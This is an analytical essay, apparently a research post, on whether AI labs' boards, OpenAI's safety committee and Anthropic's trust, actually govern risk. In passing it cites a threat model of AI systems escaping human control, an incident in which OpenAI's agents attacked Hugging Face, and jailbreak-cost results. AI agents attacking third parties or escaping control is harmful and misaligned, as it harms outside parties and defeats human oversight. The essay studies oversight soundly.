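### Paul Christiano's appointment

Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee on 9 September, two months before the lawsuit. OpenAI had to appoint someone because the terms in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) required the Foundation to have at least two directors outside the company's board within a year. Kolter was the first, and about seven weeks remained to find a second. The *OpenAI Report Card* therefore raised the suspicion that the appointment was a publicity exercise. But the agreement did not require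 OpenAI to pick a leading researcher on loss of control who thought the industry was failing, so we may learn a little about OpenAI from its choice of Christiano.

In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that joining was "not an endorsement or criticism" of OpenAI's safety practices in particular. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it rose to the occasion.

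The risk he has in mind is that AI systems take over AI research, improve very quickly and permanently escape human control, in which case he thinks most people could die. He puts the chance of catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three, and describes these figures as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. They imply that the annual risk rises after the first year. If there is no catastrophic loss of control in that year, the chance of one over the following two is about 11.5 per cent, or nearly 6 per cent a year.

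Christiano also asked the rest of the world to judge OpenAI, and all AI developers, "by externally verifiable behavior and results". This is close to asking outsiders to draw no conclusions from his appointment. They are unlikely to ignore it completely, since someone who fears a catastrophe this much has presumably concluded that the company will listen to him. But his appointment is weak evidence that it will, because he might have accepted even if he thought he had only a 10 per cent chance of being heard.

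He is keeping his job in the US government, though reports disagreed about this. The OpenAI Foundation lists him as a current senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models, while Axios's *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described his work there in the past tense. The Foundation says he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal deals with the most obvious conflict of interest, but it also means that a public body that tests every lab's models loses some of the expertise the committee gained, because evaluating models had been part of his work there.

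Three days after Christiano's appointment, Altman called for AI development to slow down and OpenAI delayed its flotation (Huo, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*). Altman also promised independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Later that month he told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). These steps are better evidence of OpenAI's intentions than the appointment, because delaying a flotation costs a company far more than adding a director.

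The director probably didn't bring about these promises, since he had been in office for only three days. He may have asked for commitments before he accepted, but 394 employees also signed a petition to slow frontier AI development, regulators were investigating, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Altman's promise on evaluators as a response to a similar one from Anthropic. More likely, the same pressure led to both the promises and his appointment.

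In early October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for METR. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the committee and others, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. They denied leaking to the press and said they had followed the company's rules as they understood them. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement.

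An outsider cannot judge who was right about the firings. They matter to the directors either way, because a part-time committee learns about problems largely from employees like the ones who were fired. In 2022 the board heard about the India test from an employee in a hallway. An employee who has just seen three colleagues fired may not tell a director about a problem.

In November, when its promise about evaluators was due, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from METR and three other research organisations would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring inside the company. Many researchers told NPR, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that this fell far short of what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agreed, but was glad it was happening at all and thought the four groups were good choices. By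 Christiano's own test, then, OpenAI improved its verifiable behaviour during his first ten weeks, but did less than it had said it would.

### How much credit do the directors deserve?

A defender of these directors could point out that outsiders see little of their work. Toner's discovery about the GPT-4 approvals took more than two years to reach the public, and did so only because the board later collapsed. Kolter's committee may have forced dozens of similar corrections that nobody has had a reason to reveal. Mikita Balesni, for example, had been working on an agreement between labs to keep AI systems' reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. The fired researchers' letter says he did so in discussion with board members as well as executives, which suggests that some directors did more than attend briefings.

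Small effects could also matter a lot. Suppose that Christiano's estimate of 15 per cent is right, that a quarter of the risk comes from OpenAI, and that a good committee could remove a twentieth of OpenAI's share. It would then lower the chance of catastrophe by about 0.19 percentage points, or one chance in 530. Few people have done anything as valuable with a few hours a month, though no outsider could detect the effect.

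The sceptic's case is that OpenAI's safety directors and their powers came only after outside pressure or a crisis. OpenAI created its first safety committee after its leading safety researchers resigned. The committee got its strongest powers because two attorneys general demanded them, and Christiano arrived after the attack on Hugging Face, with a legal deadline approaching. While an eminent general and a respected professor sat on the committee, testing periods shrank, safety teams disappeared and executives reportedly dismissed a written warning about the weakness that led to the attack. OpenAI's directors have openly overruled management only once, and they lost within a week.

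Secrecy helps the defenders' argument less than it might seem to, because OpenAI leaks. Reporters have obtained its emails, private memos have come out in court, and former employees give interviews. If the committee had stopped a major model against Altman's wishes, somebody would probably have told a journalist by now. The lack of any such report is therefore fair evidence that no such fight has happened, but it is weak evidence on whether the committee made smaller requests, such as another week of tests, that executives accepted without complaint.

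So far, the safety and security directors have probably improved some decisions slightly without changing how fast OpenAI moves or how it runs its experiments. This judgement applies much more to Kolter and Nakasone than to Christiano, who had been on the committee for less than three months by early December. California's lawsuit may provide better evidence. If the case goes ahead, the state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over the committee's minutes, which would show what the directors heard about the test environments before July and whether any asked for more.

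## Does Anthropic's trust control how much risk the company takes?

Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Anthropic's trustees cannot order their company to hold back a model. They elect four of the seven directors, the directors supervise the chief executive, and he and his staff decide what to train and release. Apart from giving advice, the trustees can affect risk only through the directors they elect.

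### From a trustee to a model

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023 and created a special class of shares for it, called Class T. Morley and colleagues explain that these shares let the trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors. Anthropic tied the increases to dates and to how much money it had raised. The directors elected by the trust became a majority on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan joined the board. The business ethics professor Kingston asked on a forum whether the trust really elected a majority, and answered "Kinda". The count included Chris Liddell. Anthropic had not said that the trust chose him, so loops inferred it by elimination. The trust lost its majority in May, when Jay Kreps resigned.

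The trust now holds a single Class T share. According to Anthropic's S-1 filing, this share lets the trustees elect and remove their directors but not vote on general shareholder business. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that, according to the filing, the trustees also have no authority over daily management or strategy. A *Wall Street Journal* article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), describes the trust as able to block important decisions. Both accounts can be right if the trustees block decisions through their directors.

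The trustees' power to choose directors is much better suited to changing Anthropic's direction over several years than to stopping one release. Suppose they learn on a Monday that the company will release a model they think is dangerous on Friday. They can call Dario Amodei, the chief executive. If he disagrees, they can ask the directors they chose to raise the matter, and replace any who refuse. The new directors would then need a majority of the board to order a delay or dismiss Amodei. All this could happen by Friday only if the trustees had replacement directors waiting.

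Trustees also need to know when to act. Under the company's charter, Anthropic must notify the trust before certain actions. The examples loops gives are handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the shares, both of which could take control of the technology away from Anthropic. The trustees would have to find out some other way about a more common danger, that Anthropic itself trains or releases something it shouldn't.

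The table shows who makes the main decisions since the flotation.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Electing and removing four directors | The trustees |
| Electing the other three directors | Shareholders, with 50.1 per cent of the vote held by the founders' company |
| General shareholder resolutions | Shareholders, with the same majority for the founders |
| Hiring and dismissing the chief executive | The board |
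| Training and releasing models | Executives, under the board's supervision |
| Choosing new trustees | The existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic |

### What changed at the flotation

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, and they began trading the next day (Anthropic, 2026). By the time the sale closed on 20 November, investors had bought 1.127 billion shares for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The shares gave them very little control. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes Anthropic's warning that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

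Before Anthropic went public, ordinary shareholders elected two of the three directors outside the trust's control, Dario and Daniela Amodei. Investors with preferred shares elected the third, Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital. A general vote now fills all three seats, and a single Class F share gives the founders a majority of that vote, so the investors can no longer fill a seat themselves.

The founders' company holds the Class F share, and its seven members vote it together. If a majority cannot agree, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. Selling more stock doesn't dilute its votes. Lichtenberg reports that each founder has about 240 million ordinary shares, so together the seven own roughly a tenth of the company. Each could give away 98 per cent of those shares and keep a say in the controlling vote. The Class F share disappears once the number of founders in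 their company has been below three for 90 days.

The Class T share has no expiry date, so the trust should become more powerful when the founders leave. At that point, directors will also begin serving three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a republished Reuters report. This makes it harder for a hostile buyer to replace the board quickly.

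Shareholders have always been able to overrule the trust. The original rules included what Anthropic called failsafe provisions, which let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracked the labs' safety practices, complained that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. A Harvard Law School paper described by Fortune (2026) also noted the investors' power to terminate the trust. The paper still judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's, but said neither company had resolved the tension between mission and profit.

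After reading the S-1, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes on a few specified matters. Requiring their agreement may be a weak check on the founders, even though many people joined Anthropic because they worried about AI. Employees who own stock and admire their chief executive may side with him against five trustees they have never met. OpenAI's employees mostly backed Sam Altman against the board that had dismissed him.

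A veto is a poor signal of how well a lab manages risk if management can often overrule it. Anthropic's founders would probably overrule the trust only rarely, though they might do it when the stakes were highest. A public fight with a former Federal Reserve chair would be embarrassing, and employees might refuse to go along.

Outsiders know more about these arrangements than they did a few months ago. On 7 October loops could read the company's charter, but not the trust agreement or a separate voting agreement that might restrict whom the trustees appoint. On 22 October the *Journal* still described the trust's terms as undisclosed. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic published the S-1 with 33 exhibits four days later. For the trust's first three years, outsiders who trusted Anthropic because of it were therefore relying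 largely on the company's own summary.

### A central banker and an astrophysicist

Anthropic (2026) announced Ben Bernanke's appointment to the trust in July. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, said his judgement would help it anticipate "how advanced AI affects workforces and economies". Bernanke said the outcome of AI would depend partly on the institutions "we build around it". Neither suggested that Bernanke would judge whether a model was safe to release.

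The reasons for choosing the other recent trustees were similar. When Anthropic announced Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's appointment in January, the trustees' chair, Neil Buddy Shah, stressed geopolitical competition and Cuéllar's background in law and international affairs. Kahn reports that Shah praised Christopher Stubbs for leading large scientific projects across universities, government and national laboratories. Stubbs has also written about how to keep research reproducible when AI models answer the same question differently each time. This work is closer to the technical problem, but still some way from finding out whether a model is hiding something from its testers.

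Mowshowitz's judgement that the trust is a good governance body and not an AI safety body therefore matches what Anthropic has said about these appointments. The distinction may not matter if the trustees can still pick directors who ask hard questions.

But trustees who cannot interpret a safety evaluation may also struggle to recognise directors who can. None of the three directors holding trust seats in October had made a career in AI safety. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. KSL does not describe this committee as having a veto over releases, which OpenAI's committee has. Narasimhan's experience with new medicines may help, but both men will need somebody else to tell them whether Anthropic tested a model properly.

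For now, that person can be one of the founders, since Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei are all leading AI researchers. This will become harder as founders leave, because the trust will gain influence while their technical knowledge goes with them. The trustees elect their own successors and could add a safety researcher long before then. They had two vacancies to fill in the autumn of 2026 and gave the first to Stubbs.

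### An empty seat and a new job

The trustees had still not filled Kreps's seat on the board in October, five months after he resigned. If he left because of a conflict of interest, as loops presumes, his departure may show that someone was taking independence seriously. Anthropic is so large that the trustees may also have struggled to find a good candidate with no ties to a customer, supplier or competitor.

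The empty seat still made Dario Amodei harder to overrule. If his sister voted with him, overruling him on a full board would take four of the five directors outside the Amodei family. While the seat was empty, it would have taken all four of the others, because he could break a tie. If each of these outside directors had a 70 per cent chance of opposing him on some question, and they decided independently, the chance of overruling him would be 53 per cent with a full board and 24 per cent with the empty seat.

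These months were unusually important because Anthropic was preparing to go public. It filed confidentially on 1 June and prepared the terms, presumably including the founders' special share, while the trust lacked a working majority. From August until Stubbs joined in October, the trust had only three of its five members.

The trust was short of members partly because Cuéllar had become an Anthropic executive. While he was a trustee, the trust appointed Narasimhan to the board and made Bernanke a trustee. Nobody has shown that Cuéllar was lenient with the company in the hope of a job. He had spent much of his career on law and international affairs, so he was an obvious candidate for chief global affairs officer. A company can also decide to hire someone after working with him, without either side having planned it.

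The larger problem is that the remaining trustees may now think Anthropic might offer them executive jobs, which would give them another reason to stay on good terms with the company. They own no shares, but press reports put their pay at hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, which might already make some people reluctant to lose the position.

A waiting period would reduce this temptation. American law already applies one to auditors. An accounting firm generally cannot audit a listed company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for that firm during the previous year. Anthropic could promise not to hire trustees for two years after they leave the trust. It would occasionally lose a good recruit, but outsiders would have less reason to wonder whether the prospect of a job had influenced a trustee's decisions.

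Because the trust elects most of Anthropic's board, Nasdaq classes the company as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the usual requirement for an independent nominating committee. KSL reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. The trust is meant to keep the board independent of management, but its control of the board allowed an executive to help nominate directors. The trustees still have the final say on the four seats they fill, so the practical harm may be small.

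### The board and the Responsible Scaling Policy

The Responsible Scaling Policy is the best place to look for the directors' influence on risk. It sets out the dangers Anthropic tests for and the safeguards it requires as its models improve. From October 2024 until Anthropic overhauled the policy in February 2026, under its terms the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the trust.

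The same two people decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. They then had to send their decision and the evidence behind it to the board and the trust before going ahead. This gave the directors and trustees information they could act on, which the boards of Massey and Boeing often lacked. But Kaplan became responsible scaling officer in October 2024, so from then on both decision-makers were founders, and the directors could stop a decision only by overruling them.

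Anthropic loosened the policy at least twice under these rules. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the security standard that the model was about to need, so that the standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it dropped the policy's best-known promise, to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. Kaplan told *Time* that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped while competitors carried on. Anthropic promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a plan for reducing them.

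If the company followed its own rules, the board approved both changes. The trust had elected only one of the directors at the time of the first, in early May 2025, and about half of them by the second, in February 2026. Two decisions are not much evidence, and the directors may have insisted on the new risk reports in return for their approval. They may also have agreed with Kaplan that a pause by one company would achieve little. Still, a board that existed mainly to keep the company to its limits would probably have resisted giving up the most important one. The approvals suggest that these directors share management's view of risk more than they restrain management.

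According to *The Filing*, an anonymous blog post on thesythesis.ai, the trust can also request an outside review of the risk reports. If so, this may be the trustees' most useful power over safety, because they could get expert advice without depending on the executives for it. Such a review would resemble the independent security review that a director in Lowry and colleagues' study persuaded her fellow directors to commission.

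### When safety becomes expensive

In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly" (Ortutay, 2026). Until then, Anthropic doesn't have to choose between its shareholders and its mission.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain what a public benefit corporation can do. Musk offered so much more than Twitter was worth that its directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they thought he would be bad for public debate. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more room to refuse such an offer. But the trust and the founders' votes make a hostile takeover about the least likely way for Anthropic to lose its mission.

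The legal duty is much weaker against gradual change. Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it benefits society. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) contains the company's assessment of its own progress and a commentary from the trust. The report is due every year, so the trustees can use it to disagree in public. They can also replace directors who they think are neglecting the public benefit. But people whom the company harms cannot sue to enforce the balance between profit and mission. Delaware law reserves such lawsuits for shareholders, who in a listed company must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

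In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (2026), Frazier and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School discussed what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts with profit. Tallarita's own research gives reason to doubt that letting directors consider other people is enough when they have no incentive to do so. *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021), by Lucian Bebchuk, Kobi Kastiel and Tallarita, examined more than 100 sales of companies to private equity firms under state laws that let directors consider employees, customers and communities. The directors bargained for higher prices for shareholders, and often for benefits for executives and themselves, but got almost nothing for anyone else.

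This objection applies only partly to Anthropic. Four of its directors were chosen by trustees who own no shares, so they can disappoint shareholders without necessarily losing their seats. Directors of the companies Tallarita studied had no such protection. But the trust cannot make directors willing to use that freedom, and those who come from business may think about a decision much as other companies' directors would.

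The founders' votes also protect Anthropic from impatient shareholders as long as the founders remain careful, but the same votes would protect the founders if they became reckless. Bebchuk and Kastiel argued in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017) that founders' control tends to become more harmful over time, as their skills go out of date and they own less of the company. Malmendier and Tate found that celebrated chief executives did most of their damage where shareholders had little power. Someone who worries more about AI than share prices may accept these drawbacks, because Anthropic's shareholders could easily want it to move faster.

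Investors can put pressure on Anthropic without voting. Mowshowitz says the company has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power and had $131 billion in cash before going public. It will have to earn or raise most of the difference. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burns through billions.

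Some of the financial pressure on Anthropic comes from its contracts. Rijo found that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If holding back a model for safety reasons cut Anthropic's chance of meeting those targets from 80 per cent to 70 per cent (these odds are invented), the decision would lower its expected funding by $3 billion, even though Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes. A director may feel free to support the delay and still vote against it because she thinks the company needs the money.

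### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November, ten days after the flotation closed, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had put off training its next large model by at least six weeks, until January. The company would use the time to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that smaller research projects would continue. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research meant to make AI more capable.

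Anthropic's executives delayed their next model soon after telling investors that the business depended on using AI to improve AI. The delay went further than some readers of the S-1 had expected. Mowshowitz had concluded from the filing in October that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company but would not slow down unless the whole industry did.

The delay is better evidence than any of the board appointments that Anthropic manages risk carefully, though the direct benefit may be small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Six weeks would also set back a careless lab about as much as a careful one, but the careful lab would gain more because it can use the time to fix weaknesses that might otherwise lead to a theft or an accident. If Anthropic reports in January on what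 it fixed, outsiders will be able to judge the delay much better.

The chief executive announced the delay, and deciding when to train a model is management's job. The directors may have asked for the delay, or they may only have approved it or heard about it. If minutes showed that Narasimhan and Liddell's committee had questioned the company's security and told management to improve it, that would be the clearest example yet of the trust having an effect at Anthropic. If Amodei had already decided and the directors simply agreed, the board's membership made no difference to the delay.

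Even in that case, outsiders could learn something from the trust about Amodei and the other founders. In 2023, before they had a large business to protect, they gave away the right to elect most of the board. Founders who cared only about growth would have had little reason to do that. The trust and the delay may reflect the same concern about AI, so an outsider who already knows about the delay learns less from the list of trustees, much as investors learned less from a second honoured director than from the first.

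The list matters more if management changes. Suppose that over the next ten years there is a 20 per cent chance that most of the founders leave and careless executives take over, and a 20 per cent chance that the founders stay but competition makes them careless. The trust would be in a strong position in the first case, because the founders' special share would be gone and the trustees would still elect most of the board. If the trust restored caution half the time in that case, it would reduce the total risk of careless management by 10 percentage points.

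The trust would be much weaker if the founders became careless, because they could overrule it with the employees' help. If it stopped them only one time in ten, it would lower the chance of a careless Anthropic by another 2 percentage points, to 28 per cent, compared with 40 per cent without the trust. Most of that reduction depends on the trustees being able to tell, without the founders' advice, whether a new chief executive is being careful.

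## How much can an outsider infer from a lab's board?

The simplest way to test whether a lab's board indicates how well it manages risk is to compare labs. If labs with more expert directors also managed risk better, outsiders could use a list of directors as a rough indicator without knowing why the two are related. The comparison needs a measure of risk management that does not depend on the board, and the available ratings only partly provide one.

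### What the ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew about. The overall score averages the six areas, on a scale where a C is 2.0 and an A is 4.0. The highest score, Anthropic's 2.66, is only a C+. OpenAI (2.28), Google DeepMind (2.01) and Meta (1.32) came next, and xAI got 0.65.

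SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, rates companies' safety frameworks, the policies in which they explain how they will find, measure and limit catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks that twelve companies have published against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34 per cent and OpenAI 33 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

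Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than its framework promises. Its score can also fall because it changes the document's wording. In July 2025 Google DeepMind scored 90 per cent for having a committee that advises management on risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), a table of SaferAI's scores. The company then replaced the names of three internal councils in its framework with the phrase "appropriate governance function", and its score fell to 10 per cent. Outsiders don't know whether the councils stopped meeting.

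The index draws on wider evidence, including news reports and tests of models, but it also relies mainly on what companies disclose. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that only five of the nine companies completed the institute's survey. Completing it is one of the index's 37 indicators. The index, which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment. The next month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The index had shown a related gap, since OpenAI had told the institute that outside testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company.

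Both ratings also score governance, so a lab gets a higher rating partly for having an impressive oversight body, and comparing that rating with the board would be circular. Governance and accountability is one of the index's six areas. One of its four indicators concerns the company's legal structure, and the other three concern whistleblowing. Risk governance also appears among the indicators for safety frameworks. Leaving out both areas makes little difference, though. By a rough calculation from the published grades, Anthropic would score about 2.6, OpenAI 2.3, Google DeepMind 2.1 and Meta 1.2, which is the same order as before.

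Governance matters more in SaferAI's ratings, where it makes up a quarter of the total. A board committee that oversees risk is worth up to 2.5 points out of 100, and so is an oversight body outside the board. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee contributed about 2.3 of OpenAI's 33 points, and Anthropic's trust contributed about 1.9 of Anthropic's 34. Without the governance section, OpenAI would overtake Anthropic, with 33 per cent to Anthropic's 29 per cent.

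An outsider can probably infer little from a board committee. Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90 per cent for board oversight of risk, the same as OpenAI, but 10 per cent overall.

The two ratings are not independent of each other either. The institute took its indicators for safety frameworks and some of the evidence from SaferAI, though its own reviewers did the grading.

### A comparison of six labs

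SaferAI rated all seven American companies that build frontier models. The table covers six of them. It omits xAI, which has since become part of SpaceX, because SpaceX's directors did not oversee the framework that SaferAI scored. The table counts outside directors and trustees who had made a career in AI safety or cybersecurity by late 2025. The count is rough, and it excludes Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's Foundation later.

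| Lab | Outside experts | Index score | SaferAI score | SaferAI score without governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 (Kolter, Nakasone) | 2.28 | 33% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 0 | 2.66 | 34% | 29% |
| Google DeepMind | 0 | 2.01 | 20% | 23% |
| Meta | 0 | 1.32 | 21% | 23% |
| Amazon | 1 (Alexander) | Not rated | 18% | 17% |
| Microsoft | 0 | Not rated | 18% | 16% |

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings of the same labs agree. It is 1 if they match exactly, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. When there are no ties, the formula is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of labs and d is the difference between a lab's two ranks. For six labs, n(n² − 1) is 210. If the orderings differ only in two separate swaps of neighbouring labs, Σd² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/210, or about 0.89.

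Six labs can be ranked in 720 orders. Of these, 12 match a given order that closely, and another 12 come equally close to reversing it, so chance would produce a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, 3.3 per cent of the time. The next possible correlation down is 0.83, which chance would equal or beat 5.8 per cent of the time, so it misses the usual 5 per cent threshold. The index covers only four of the six labs, and with four even a perfect match would miss that threshold.

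In the table, the correlation between the number of experts and SaferAI's score without governance is 0.34, which is far from the threshold, even though ties make the threshold approximate. One defensible change to the count can change the result substantially. If Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher but not a safety specialist, counts as a second expert at Amazon, the correlation falls to 0.21. If Dario Amodei counts at Anthropic despite being its chief executive, it rises to 0.63. Ranking the boards by prestige would be worse, because someone would have to decide, for example, whether a Nobel laureate in chemistry ranks above a former commerce secretary.

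This result is no reason to think boards are uninformative. A study would need about 30 labs to have an 80% chance of detecting even a true correlation of 0.5, which would make directors quite a useful guide.

A high correlation would also have been hard to interpret, because the labs differ in their founders' views, funding and regulation. Anthropic's founders set up the trust and also wrote an unusually detailed safety framework, probably because they were worried about AI from the start. Google and Microsoft can pay for safety research out of other businesses, while OpenAI depends on investors. Two attorneys general imposed conditions on OpenAI's board that no other lab faces. A statistical model could adjust for these differences if there were more labs. With only six, it would have to estimate five numbers (one for each of the three differences, one for the directors and a baseline),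 so it could fit almost any pattern.

Tests of the models themselves avoid the circularity because they do not score governance. In July, the research group FAR.AI found in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the safeguards of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model held, while those of an xAI model and a Google model each broke for under $300. Anthropic and OpenAI are also the two labs with special oversight bodies, but among four labs there would be a one-in-six chance of this match even if those bodies had nothing to do with safeguards.

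Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes results from 17 such tests. It appears to be the tracker that *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) called independent. That description needs qualifying, because Zico Kolter co-founded Gray Swan and chairs OpenAI's safety committee. This does not make the results wrong, but anyone using them to judge that committee should know about it.

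### What one appointment is worth

An outsider can still work out how much a single appointment should change their view of a lab. Suppose they think the lab is as likely to be well run as badly run. Suppose also that 80 per cent of well-run labs and 60 per cent of badly run ones would appoint an eminent director without special powers. Among 100 labs of each kind, 80 well-run labs and 60 badly run ones would make the appointment. Of those 140 labs, 57 per cent are well run, so the appointment should raise the outsider's estimate that the lab is well run from 50 to 57 per cent.

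Now suppose that the director could block releases, and that 50 per cent of well-run labs but only 10 per cent of badly run ones would appoint a director with that power. Of the 60 labs that do, 50 are well run, which raises the estimate to 83 per cent. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often either kind of lab makes such appointments. The two results differ because of Spence's condition, that a signal must be harder for bad firms to send than for good ones.

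The table shows how the answer depends on what the outsider thought beforehand.

| Estimate beforehand | Eminent director appointed | No eminent director | Blocking power granted | No blocking power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 11% | 56% | 12% |
| 50% | 57% | 33% | 83% | 36% |
| 80% | 84% | 67% | 95% | 69% |

When most labs have an eminent director on the board, an outsider learns more from a board that lacks one than from a board that has one. On these figures, having an eminent director raises an estimate of 50 per cent to 57 per cent, while lacking one lowers it to 33 per cent. Every lab therefore has a reason to appoint one.

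Eminent directors are not independent pieces of evidence, because one can bring in the next, as at Theranos. Repeating the calculation for five of them would therefore overstate the evidence, raising the estimate from 50 to 81 per cent. If 95 per cent of well-run labs and 90 per cent of badly run ones would add a second eminent director to the first, the second raises the estimate only from 57 to 58 per cent.

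Outsiders also have to judge whether a power on paper would work in practice. Suppose there is an even chance that a lab's announced veto is real. If it isn't, management can get round it, and gives up no more by granting it than by granting an ordinary seat. Averaged over the two cases, 65 per cent of well-run labs and 35 per cent of badly run ones would announce such a veto. The announcement would then raise the estimated chance that the lab is well run to 65 per cent, instead of the 83 per cent for a veto known to be real.

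If a regulator requires the power, both kinds of lab will grant it, so the estimate should not change. This applies to much of the authority of OpenAI's committee, which the company accepted as a condition of restructuring. The committee may still reduce risk, but its existence is poor evidence of what OpenAI would have done without the requirement. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, created their trust voluntarily.

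"Well run" is relative here. Suppose that a well-run lab has a 5 per cent chance of a serious incident each year and a badly run one has a 15 per cent chance. An outsider who knew nothing about a lab would put its chance at 10 per cent. Learning of the ordinary appointment would lower that estimate to 9.3 per cent, and learning of the blocking power would lower it to 6.7 per cent. Only the second change is large enough that a regulator or an insurer might care about it.

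### Signs that oversight is working

Better evidence would be something that a working committee produces and a decorative one usually does not. Six signs seem most useful:

- The committee has blocked or delayed a release that management wanted.
- It has staff of its own, who can read test results and run further tests without asking the executives.
- Its members can talk to the safety teams without the chief executive present, and employees who speak to them keep their jobs.
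- It can publish its conclusions, including disagreements, without management's approval.
- Management cannot easily remove its members or take away their powers.
- Members who resign explain why.

A delay against management's wishes would be the most persuasive evidence that a committee works. Suppose that over two years, 30 per cent of working committees and 2 per cent of decorative ones cause a delay that becomes public. Seeing such a delay would raise an outsider's estimate that the committee works from 50 per cent to 94 per cent. Seeing none would lower it only to 42 per cent, because most working committees would not have caused one either. The delay has to hurt the lab to count, since a committee can easily ask for two more weeks of testing on a product that was going to be late anyway.

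Labs could reveal much of this without giving away secrets. Once a year, a committee could publish how many releases it reviewed, how often it asked for more tests, how many days it delayed releases and how many people work for it. Executives might worry that frequent test requests or long delays would make their models look dangerous. Low figures would be ambiguous too, but if they fell to zero just as releases became more frequent, outsiders would at least have reason to ask why.

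Even outside evaluators rarely have the right to publish. None of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined commits the company to letting outside evaluators report their findings without interference. Anthropic has made a start, since its trust can comment in the company's yearly public benefit report.

A committee that nobody can dismiss may become lazy or eccentric, and its members could be wrong about a model. Fixed terms of several years, with removal only for misconduct, would give members some security without making them permanent.

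### What the new laws will reveal

Three state laws will make some of this visible. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the first, California's SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes their internal governance and their use of outside assessors (Mayer Brown, 2025). They must also publish a report with each new frontier model. The report must disclose whether outside evaluators took part, but developers can redact it to protect trade secrets or security, according to ZwillGen.

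Labs publish these reports only with models they release. If a committee blocks a release, the law does not require the lab to disclose that decision, even though it would be the best evidence that the committee works.

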